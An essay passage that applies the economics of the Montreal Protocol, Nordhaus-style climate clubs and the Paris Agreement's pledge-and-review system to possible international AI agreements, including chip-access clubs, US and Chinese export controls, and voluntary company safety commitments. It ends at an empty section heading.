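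A threat that works never has to be carried out, so its effect is hard to measure. In one case Barrett describes, Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade, and the hint was enough. The parties also reserved the right to restrict products made with ozone-depleting substances, even if the products did not contain them. They had not needed to use this right when Barrett wrote. He thought the sanctions clearly broke the world trade system's rule against discrimination, though no government had complained.

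### Waiting for enough signatures

A tipping point doesn't help the first country to join, which in the example would get −3 instead of 9. Treaties address this with a minimum-participation clause, which suspends all obligations until enough countries have ratified. If the clause in the example requires seven members, a country that signs early risks nothing, because it keeps getting 9 until the seventh joins.

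To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. It did so on 1 January 1989. The consumption requirement meant that the ban on trade with non-members could not begin until countries accounting for most of the market had joined.

A clause like this can also discourage free-riding without a trade ban. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003; journal version 2009) model a three-stage game in which countries first agree on the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In equilibrium, only some countries sign, just enough for the treaty to take effect. The model also explains why countries that don't intend to sign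 may still support the clause.

The ten-country example, without trade, shows why they might. If the threshold is nine, each of the nine members gets 5 and the outsider gets 9. No member wants to drop out, because the treaty would then lapse and that member would get 0. A country that expects to be the outsider prefers this threshold to one of five, which would give it only 5, or one of ten, which would force it to join and give it 6.

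But writing the threat of collapse into a treaty doesn't make the threat any more believable than it was in Barrett's original example. If one of the nine countries refused to sign, the other eight would be tempted to negotiate a new treaty with a lower threshold. A minimum-participation clause is more reliable when, as in the Montreal Protocol, it mainly serves to get countries past the tipping point and a trade ban then keeps them in.

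### Paying the countries that had less to gain

A trade ban can also push a country into a treaty that leaves it worse off. Suppose one of the ten countries doesn't care about the ozone layer. With no treaty, it gets 9 from trade. Once the other nine have joined and imposed a ban, it gets nothing if it stays out and 5 if it joins. It will join, but it will be 4 worse off than with no treaty. The other nine could easily compensate it by paying about 0.44 each, since each gains 2 from its membership, 1 from the cut and 1 from trade.

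The protocol gave developing countries later deadlines, and in 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help pay for their transition. China and India joined after that. Barrett thinks these payments helped make the Montreal sanctions fair, but he doubts that payments achieve much by themselves, since somebody has to enforce the promise to pay. In his account, the fund changed the cooperation problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

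### Could an AI treaty copy it?

*The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the harms of technology, presents the Montreal Protocol as a source of lessons for AI. It says representatives of 198 nations signed in 1987, but 198 is the present membership, and the original number was 46. The difference matters to anyone copying the treaty, because an agreement that starts small and grows needs very different rules from one that everybody signs at once.

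Barrett opposed copying the Montreal Protocol for climate change. Almost all production causes greenhouse gas emissions, so sanctions would have to cover most of world trade, and nobody could work out the emissions behind every product. AI looks more like ozone in this respect, because advanced systems depend on compute from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An AI treaty could therefore apply its trade rules to a fairly narrow set of goods.

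Substitutes for advanced AI are harder to find than substitutes for CFCs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Current AI may be an acceptable substitute for more advanced systems in a hospital or a bank. But a government that wants AI to stay ahead of a rival cannot get that advantage from a system the rival also has, whereas a refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. AI companies that have staked their business on more capable models may also resist restrictions more as oil companies have than as CFC makers did.

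It is also less clear that a leading power in AI would gain by holding back alone. Every tonne of CFCs that the United States gave up did some good for Americans, whatever other countries did. If one state stops short of a dangerous AI system and another builds it, the first state's restraint may only have delayed the danger a little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes AI development as increasingly like a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities gets a disproportionate share of the rewards. A government that accepts this description will see holding back alone as a loss. A government persuaded by *The Manhattan Trap* could see it as a national gain, as the United States did with giving up CFCs. But the evidence that superintelligence would be a disaster for its maker is more disputed than the measurements of the ozone hole.

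Some proposals do include a trade restriction. Scholefield and her co-authors describe a plan by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet AI safety standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This could work on a country that buys its AI abroad, but would have less effect on one with a large home market and its own developers. In the ten-country example, a country for which trade with each partner was worth only 0.3 would get 8.7 inside the treaty and 9 outside, even if all nine others had joined. Military advantage would also weaken the incentive to join. A typical country in the example gains 6 from being inside a full treaty rather than outside it, so it would stay out if it valued being the only country to proceed at more than 6.

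An AI treaty could also borrow the minimum-participation clause, counting compute instead of consumption, so that early members wouldn't have to hold back while the largest developers carried on. But under a two-thirds rule, a state with more than a third of the world's compute could keep the treaty from taking effect by itself. If two states each had that much, both would have to join. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI already treats the involvement of the United States and China as the priority, followed by the EU.

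Some proposals offer states that are further behind in AI rewards for joining. Villalobos and Maas suggest market access and a share of AI's benefits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention with nine possible protocols, and one of its aims is to realise and share AI's benefits globally. Such offers resemble the Montreal Protocol's fund, and might appeal to a government that has no advanced AI developers and would give up little by promising not to have any. They suit the leading states less well. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that the rich countries had already found replacements for. In AI, the states with the most to give up would also have to provide the technology and money for the rewards.

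## Climate clubs and an AI club built on access to chips

A club here means a group of states that makes joining worthwhile by giving members a benefit or imposing a penalty on outsiders. Barrett opposed copying the Montreal Protocol's trade ban for climate change partly because nobody could trace the emissions behind every product. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, avoids this problem by proposing that members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing them.

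In return, each member guarantees a minimum carbon price, the least a company must pay to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits. Nordhaus prefers a common price to national emission targets because negotiators then have only one number to settle. Kyoto's negotiators had to divide a total among countries, and a majority can always propose a division that suits it better than the current one. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

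### How a small tariff changes the decision

Nordhaus divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India. Without an agreement, each sets a carbon price that reflects only the damage to itself. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and a tenth of that falls on one country, that country sets a price of $2.50. Joining a club with a $25 target price therefore requires much deeper emissions cuts, which mostly benefit other countries.

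The table shows the United States' choice when the target is $25 and all the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| **4 per cent tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if there is one. Much of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by charging the tariff on countries that are still outside. That gain disappears once every country has joined, but a country that left would still face the tariff. Nordhaus estimates that even a 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside, which is more than it would save by free-riding.

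He tested eleven tariff rates and four target prices, each equal to the assumed worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. A coalition counts as stable only if no group of regions can gain by changing their membership together. This test is stricter than the one in Barrett's early models, which considered one country at a time. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 coalitions, so a program searches among them by trial and error. Starting from one coalition, it picks some regions at random and switches each of them in or out. If all the regions that switched do better, the new coalition replaces the old one. The search ends when no switch succeeds or when the same coalitions keep recurring.

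| Target price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 at 1%; all 15 at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 at 9%; not all 15 even at 10% |

With no tariff, no region joins at any of these prices. Nordhaus also started the search for a stable coalition from Kyoto's original members, again without a tariff, and the coalition collapsed every time. The real protocol held together better, since most members complied and many accepted a second commitment period. The model probably exaggerates how quickly governments abandon unprofitable commitments.

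The club fails at a target carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. In the model, quadrupling the carbon price quadruples both the emissions cuts and the cost of avoiding the last tonne, so the total cost is sixteen times as large. The United States saves $8.2 billion by staying out of a $25 club and would save about $130 billion by staying out of a $100 club, while a given tariff hurts it no more than before. At mid-range tariffs, so few regions join that a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target.

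Countries also differ in how likely they are to join when faced with a tariff. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the cases with a tariff, China in 63 per cent, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa emits a lot of carbon for each dollar of output, so it must choose between expensive emissions cuts and tariffs.

The tariff is also a more believable threat than a general halt to emission cuts, which would hurt the countries that carried it out. When a large group of buyers taxes imports, foreign sellers accept lower prices, so a small tariff leaves the members slightly better off. Members would therefore be willing to impose it even if it didn't change what other countries do.

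### Richer trade and unequal countries

Nordhaus (2021), in *Dynamic climate clubs*, modelled clubs over many periods instead of one. In the working-paper version, Nordhaus describes the interaction between a club and rapid technological change as surprising, since neither is enough alone. This fits the arithmetic above, because cheaper clean technology lowers the cost of joining but doesn't reduce the harm from the tariff.

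Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) built a more detailed model in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, in which 19 countries and regions trade the output of 18 industries, and outsiders can retaliate. A few founding members commit first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. The founders choose the highest carbon price that every country would accept, so nobody pays the tariffs.

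| Founding members | Highest price that all accept | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $37 | 13.7% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The first row comes from slides by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2024) on an earlier version of the paper, whose other estimates differ slightly from the published ones. The largest group of founders achieves 68 per cent of the emissions cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price of $156 would bring. China's presence matters so much because founders with bigger markets can threaten bigger losses. In the slides, when only the EU and the United States found the club, Canada, Brazil and South Korea are among the first to join. China joins in the fourth round, after many of its customers, and India in the fifth. According to the slides, a club without China could also split world trade into eastern and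 western blocs.

These clubs grow partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that a country that leaves also damages its reputation, and that the damage increases with the size of the club. They add this assumption because a large club lowers the world price of fossil fuels, which makes it more attractive to be outside and burn them.

Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, finds that world welfare would be highest with a carbon price of $110, a tariff of 50 per cent, and a club of every country except Russia, some other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. Without free-riding, the best carbon price would be $130. Bourany's club is much more ambitious than Nordhaus thought possible, but its tariff is also five times the highest Nordhaus tried.

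The oil and gas producers that stay outside the club would lose heavily from a carbon tax. They gain relatively little from trade in other goods, so even a tariff high enough to stop that trade would not persuade them to join. Bourany finds that tariffs on their oil and gas do bring them in, because these threaten the income they were staying out to protect. A penalty therefore needs to threaten something the outsider values more than staying out of the treaty.

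### Retaliation, trade law and poor countries

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders accept the tariff without retaliating. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow retaliation and still get a club of all countries. In Bourany's model, retaliation makes a high carbon price harder to sustain when the club's tariffs are moderate, but a large enough club can overcome this by threatening a wider trade war. Retaliation is most dangerous to a small club, such as one just started by a few willing countries.

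Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes asking less of countries outside a leading group. The United States and the EU would form this first tier and choose their own carbon price. Everyone else would have to charge a set fraction of that price or face tariffs, and the first tier would keep the fraction just low enough to avoid a trade war. In the model, this fraction is 43 per cent. World emission cuts reach 32 per cent of the ideal level, compared with 9 per cent if the same two members cut together and the others do nothing extra. The leaders also have more reason to raise their price, since the price required of other countries rises with it. The plan depends on the leaders punishing each other for not complying. If one of them is "too big to punish", the cuts fall to 16 per cent of the ideal.

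A tariff on all goods from non-members also conflicts with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which restrict discrimination between countries. Nordhaus thinks it unwise to try to fit the tariff into existing exceptions, and wants governments to amend trade law to permit it and forbid retaliation. Mavroidis and Tarr reply that the WTO has passed only two amendments, and that they took about twenty years to become law. The club they propose relies on an existing exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, which a country may use if it also acts at home. In a dispute over Indonesian palm oil, a WTO panel accepted that limits on greenhouse gas emissions count as such measures. An earlier ruling on shrimp held that importers must also accept goods from countries that reach the same environmental goal by other means, so members of this club would promise results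 and choose their own methods.

Each member would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with goals every five years. Members would put high tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive trade with outsiders, plus a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on most of their other goods. A member that missed its goals would also face rising tariffs, so countries would have a reason both to join and to comply. Mavroidis and Tarr concede that the plan raises unsettled legal questions, though they expect a WTO panel to uphold it.

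Even if the penalty were legal, it would be too weak. In Nordhaus's model, a 10 per cent tariff could not get every country to cut emissions by 72 per cent, and net zero is even harder. The extra tariffs on carbon-intensive goods would help, but the club would also need clean technology to become much cheaper than it was in his 2011 data.

The heaviest burden could fall on poor countries that have done little to cause climate change. Nordhaus would exempt them until they reach a middle income. Mavroidis and Tarr would let developing countries with low emissions wait until 2055, lower the tariffs they face, and offer members money from a fund modelled on the Montreal Protocol's. The largest emitters would not get this leniency, even if their citizens are poor. Iverson responds to the charge that a club run by rich countries amounts to "neocolonial bullying". He argues that somebody has to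 apply pressure, and that second-tier countries gain the most because they pay a lower carbon price while others make deeper cuts.

This defence is less convincing when carbon taxes in rich countries make imports more expensive for poor ones. *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* (Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri, 2025) shows that consumers abroad bear part of the burden of a national carbon tax. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, a research summary on Lashkaripour's website, describes an arrangement that returns money to such countries and could support a carbon price of about $119 and cut emissions by about half. The summary treats the payments as a cost of keeping countries in the club, so they serve both fairness and participation. But Bourany finds that free-riding also limits how much the richer members will agree to pay.

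### The EU's border charge

No group of countries yet charges outsiders a uniform climate tariff. The EU's narrower carbon border charge, which took effect in 2026, taxes certain carbon-intensive imports based on the carbon emitted in making them, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. This protects European producers from dirtier competitors, but Mavroidis and Tarr cite estimates that it will not fully stop production from moving abroad and will do too little to make other countries cut their emissions.

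In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's trade model, if every country adopted the carbon tax that suited it best, adding the best possible border taxes would cut world emissions by only another 1.3 per cent, or 3.4 per cent of what full cooperation could add. Border taxes miss much of the world's carbon because it comes from goods and services that never cross a border. Bourany calculates that, because even traded goods contain little carbon per dollar, a border charge would have to reach $1,250 a tonne to match the pressure of a 50 per cent tariff.

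The EU also belongs to a coalition that Brazil launched at the COP30 climate talks in November 2025 to make national carbon markets more compatible. China was among the first members. The coalition does not penalize outsiders, and Nordhaus's results for climate clubs depend on such a penalty.

### Access to chips as a reason to join

An AI club could offer its members access to specialised chips, a more valuable benefit than low tariffs. Trager and colleagues (2023) propose a certification plan in which certified states would withhold inputs such as these chips from uncertified states and refuse to import goods they made with the help of AI. A certified state that kept selling chips to outsiders could lose its certification and be cut off too. The plan assesses whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies, and it excludes military AI, where states may be most tempted to proceed alone.

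A club can withhold advanced chips because few companies can make them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) divides the inputs to AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone who obtains software or data can copy it, but the production of advanced chips has several chokepoints. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. A climate club needs members with a large share of world trade before its tariffs hurt, whereas a chip club needs only the few governments that control these chokepoints, provided all of them join.

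Suppose a government gains 10 from imported chips, has no other source of chips, and would lose 6 by accepting the treaty's limits on AI. Whether it joins the treaty depends on the exporters' policy.

| Exporters' policy | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell to everyone** | 4 | 10 |
| **Sell to members only** | 4 | 0 |
| **Refuse this country whatever it does** | −6 | 0 |

Only the second policy gives the government a reason to join the treaty. The third harms the government just as much if it stays out, but the harm continues if it signs. Even a severe export ban therefore gives a government no reason to join unless joining lifts the ban.

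A government's decision to join also depends on what the treaty demands. If the treaty's limits reduce the government's payoff by 3 instead of 6, joining becomes more attractive. If they reduce it by more than 10, perhaps because the government expects to win a race for advanced AI, it will stay out even if it loses access to chips, like the oil producers in Bourany's model. Access to chips may therefore be enough to persuade governments to accept safety standards, but not to halt AI development.

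### What the American and Chinese controls reward

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to remote access, which had let Chinese companies use such chips in data centres abroad without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, except for sales to qualifying customers with American headquarters.

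The rule deals with a problem any chip club would face. An outsider that can rent computing power from a member's data centre has little reason to join. Members would have to police their cloud companies as well as their exporters, and some of the burden would fall on countries the club is not targeting.

But the American rule sorts customers by where they have their headquarters, rather than by whether their governments have accepted a set of standards, as a club would. A Chinese company could meet every safety standard that Trager and colleagues might propose, and its supplier would still need a licence. BIS (2026), the US agency that administers export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. The agency's mission statement includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Controls with that aim are closest to the third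 row of the table. They may slow a rival and serve American security, but they do not offer the rival a way to regain access to the market.

China proposed its own AI export controls in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. The commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. Controls on exports cannot replace the chips that Chinese companies have trouble importing, but they give Beijing something to withhold in return. Two sets of controls could lead to a bargain in which both governments relax them. They could also divide countries into separate blocs, the outcome Farrokhi and Lashkaripour fear for a climate club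 without China.

### Joining the club or building a separate supply

A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them. Suppose the government in the example develops a domestic supply worth 2 to it, which it would use only if it could not import better chips. Under the members-only policy, it gets 2 if it stays out and 4 if it joins, so it still joins. Once its own chips are worth more than 4, it stays out. Exclusion gives it a reason to develop chips that valuable, and factories already running will not close just because exporters change their policy. A tariff creates a milder version of this problem, since an outsider can look for other customers and is not pushed to reproduce an entire industry.

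Exporters can delay this by withholding the machines and designs as well as the chips. The November rule includes controls on the design and manufacture of advanced chips, which may keep a rival's domestic supply small for years but also give it more reason to spend heavily on becoming independent. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the rival can master the hardest steps in making chips, and models of climate clubs are of little help in judging that. In either case, if governments restrict chips for ten years before offering access through a treaty, the rival will have had that long to learn to do without them.

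The rival must also believe that joining would end the restrictions. In the example, a government with no chips of its own joins if it sees more than a 60 per cent chance that the exporters will keep their word. With a domestic supply worth 2, it needs more than a 75 per cent chance, because it has less to gain. With a supply worth 4, it is indifferent about joining even if it trusts the exporters completely. A climate club's promise is easier to believe, since its members profit from trading freely with a new member and have little reason to break that promise. In a chip club, many exporters want to withhold chips anyway, so their promise to sell chips is much harder to believe than their threat to withhold them.

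Exporters also have reason to hesitate, because a government can quickly restore a tariff but cannot recall chips it has already shipped. A member could stock up on chips, leave the treaty and use them for a breakout. Rented computing power would be a safer benefit, since the data centre's owner can cut off customers from a country that leaves. Checks on the chips themselves could serve a similar purpose. The United States has now restricted rentals to Chinese companies, but as part of a treaty it could grant licences to companies from any country that accepted the treaty's limits.

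The best precedent for this kind of bargain is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offers access to civilian nuclear energy to states that give up nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this type of regime the only multilateral option with a strong record for powerful military technology. It has worked mainly on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting such a technology when they had no substitute for it. Offering access to chips could likewise fail to persuade the states that lead in AI.

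## The Paris Agreement and voluntary AI commitments

The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015, lets each party choose its own commitment, and the parties then examine one another's progress. Economists call this procedure pledge and review. Kyoto's negotiators, by contrast, had bargained over binding targets. The Paris Agreement also differs from a club because it neither rewards members nor penalises outsiders. Most of the promises that states and companies have made about AI safety are similar to pledge and review.

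### How the agreement works

Each party to the Paris Agreement submits a pledge, or nationally determined contribution, every five years. Article 4.2 requires a party to maintain contributions "that it intends to achieve" (quoted in Harstad 2020, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*). A government therefore breaks the treaty if it submits no pledge, but not if it tries to meet its pledge and fails. Each government also chooses its own base year. In the first round, the EU promised to cut emissions by 40 per cent from their 1990 level, and the United States by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level. Russia promised a cut of 25 to 30 per cent from 1990, although its emissions had already fallen steeply since then.

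Every two years, the parties report their emissions and their progress under common rules, with more leeway for poor countries. Experts from other countries review the reports, and governments can question one another about them. Every five years, a "global stocktake" compares the combined effort with the agreement's goal, which is to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement's compliance committee is not allowed to punish anyone.

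Governments calculate most emissions rather than measuring them directly. They multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. Burning a tonne of ordinary hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a power station that burns a million tonnes emits about 2.4 million. Outside researchers can repeat the calculation from energy and trade statistics. Some countries, including Britain and Switzerland, also compare some of their reported figures with measured concentrations of gases in the air.

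Estimates for forests and farmland are much less certain. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about 0.16 billion less than in 2024, but the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) could not say whether emissions had really fallen. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) attributes the apparent decline to land use, where the figures fluctuate from year to year, and notes that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels kept rising.

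A government cannot easily hide its emissions by refusing to cooperate. The United States asked UNEP to remove American data from its 2025 report, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called this "obviously impossible".

### Why modest terms can attract more members

The economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole called pledge and review "completely inadequate" in 2015. If nobody enforces the pledges, a government might promise only what it was going to do anyway. Harstad explains why it might promise somewhat more. No government can be sure that the others will accept, ratify and keep the agreement. If a slightly more ambitious pledge makes this more likely, a government may benefit from offering it. When every party does this, the agreement becomes more valuable, and each party has more reason to protect it.

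In Harstad's model, each member acts as if it gave every other member's payoff a weight of w. A weight of 1 produces the deep cuts of the small-coalition model. A weight of 0 means that each considers only itself, and pledge and review falls somewhere between. In the notation of the small-coalition model, a country abates b/c for its own sake, and a member of a coalition of m countries adds w(m − 1)b/c for the sake of the others. It has no reason to leave as long as

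m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

At a weight of 1 the limit is three, as before. The table shows the largest stable treaty that the formula gives for each weight in the ten-country example with b = c = 1.

| Weight on other members | Members | Abatement by each member | Total abatement | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 2/9 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 25.5 |

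Each member abates three units in every row. At a lower weight, a member cares less about each partner but has more partners, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The broad treaty therefore nearly doubles total abatement without any member abating more, though the total is still far below the 100 units under full cooperation.

Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, found the same mechanism in a slightly different model, in which members count only a fraction of the harm their emissions do to the coalition. Members lose very little by relaxing their targets slightly, because the original targets were the best for them as a group. A country that leaves loses more from the weaker targets, because it makes no cuts itself and depends entirely on the others' cuts. In the ten-country example, when members count all of the harm, a four-country treaty with deep cuts gives each member a payoff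 of 14, and a country that left would get 15.5. When they count only two-thirds of the harm, both get 13.5. Relaxing the targets lowers a member's payoff by 0.5 and a free-rider's by 2, so the fourth country is now willing to stay. Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, conclude that modest targets can explain why some treaties have more members and more success than the standard model predicts, although such targets cannot achieve the best possible outcome.

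Deep cuts can still be better if enough countries would accept them. Suppose six of the ten countries would join on any terms, much as EU members tend to join together. With a weight of 1, they would abate six units each, for a world total of 40, compared with 30 under the broad treaty. The ten countries would also be better off in total (290 against 255), but the gain would go to the four outside. The six members would get 22 each, compared with 25.5 under the broad treaty, so they would vote for the broad treaty even though it is worse overall. With seven such countries, the members would get 27.5 each and would choose the deep cuts.

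Harstad uses this comparison to explain why governments chose binding targets in 1997 and pledges in 2015. By 2015, there were more countries to attract, because several developing countries had become large emitters whose participation mattered. There were also fewer that would join regardless, because seven of Kyoto's original signatories had declared that they would not contribute to its second period.

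Modest pledges are also easier to keep. Suppose all ten countries join, and that if one cheats, cooperation ends for good in the next period. Under the deep treaty, a country gains 40.5 per period by complying, compared with having no treaty, or 81 once by cheating. It will comply if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Under the modest treaty, it gains 16 per period by complying or 18 once by cheating, so it will comply even if it values the next period only a ninth as much as the present one.

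These results depend on how the cost of clean technology is modelled. In *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, Eichner and Schopf (2020) put Harstad's bargaining into a model where the cost of investing in green energy also depends on how much green energy a country already has. They find that, over a wide range of assumptions, a Kyoto-style treaty of 37 countries leads to lower emissions and higher welfare than a Paris-style treaty of 195. The simple formula shows how this can happen. If 37 countries could be held together at a weight of 1, each would add 36 units to what it would abate alone, for a total of 1,332. At the weight that just keeps 195 countries in, each would add two units, for a total of 390.

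The theory also provides little information about how large the weight is in practice. If it were zero, all ten countries in the example would sign and then abate one unit each, the same amount as with no treaty. The Paris Agreement's long membership list is consistent with a weight of zero, so any evidence of success has to come from the pledges and from emissions.

### What the pledges have achieved

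Harstad counts 195 signatories to the Paris Agreement, but only around two thirds of countries had submitted new pledges in time for UNEP's 2026 assessment, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The assessment measures the gap between the pledges and a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP considers it too late to stay below 1.5°C throughout.

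| Change in emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **If countries fulfil their new pledges** | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| **Path back to 1.5°C by 2100** | −18% | −45% |

Even if countries also carry out the pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above this path and 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C. UNEP projects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if governments fulfil their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.

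Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, Carbon Brief reports. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but also notes that solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Some of the slowdown would probably have happened without the Paris Agreement, but nobody knows how much.

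Rogelj is less positive about the pledges themselves. Many countries need stronger policies to meet theirs, and those on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver anyway. Countries in the second group will pass every review without changing their behaviour. This is what one would expect from Gollier and Tirole's criticism, and it suggests that many governments give little weight to others' interests.

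The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in its projections. The agreement's review process could not prevent the withdrawal. In the broad treaty of the ten-country example, a member gets a payoff of 25.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it will leave if a new government cares slightly less about warming than the last one did.

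### Who has promised what about AI

The oldest of the current AI commitments come from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by a summit in France in February 2025, to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own limit, as each country does under the Paris Agreement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, all among the twenty signatories.

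Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI.) The law firm Arnold & Porter described it in November 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start before they know what standard to apply.

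Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

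The United States and China have made a separate arrangement. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily called candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

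The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks were still pending, with an agenda but no announced result. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not public who would staff the channel or how alerts would be handled.

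| | What outsiders can check | Who reviews it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris Agreement** | Emissions, with some uncertainty | Foreign experts and the other parties | No penalty |
| **Seoul commitments** | Whether a company has published a framework | The company, with outsiders if it chooses | No set penalty |
| **White House Accord** | Whether auditors and safety teams are in place on time | Auditors hired by the company | No known penalty; the commitments are voluntary |
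| **Paris Call** | Very little, without deadlines or common limits | Outside testers "where appropriate" | No known penalty |
| **US–China dialogue and channel** | Whether the meetings take place | The two governments | Not public |

The main difference from the Paris Agreement is that compliance is harder to check. Outsiders can see that a company has a safety framework, but they cannot easily see whether it followed the framework when it decided to release a model, and AI has no equivalent of fuel statistics from which they could work it out. The auditors under the White House Accord could help if the companies give them enough access and publish what they find. But unlike a review team from another country, an auditor depends on its client for future business.

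A government can turn companies' promises into law, which gives them an advantage over promises by states. American companies that would all like to slow down, but fear losing ground to one another, could ask Congress to bind them all.

### Modest promises between two powers

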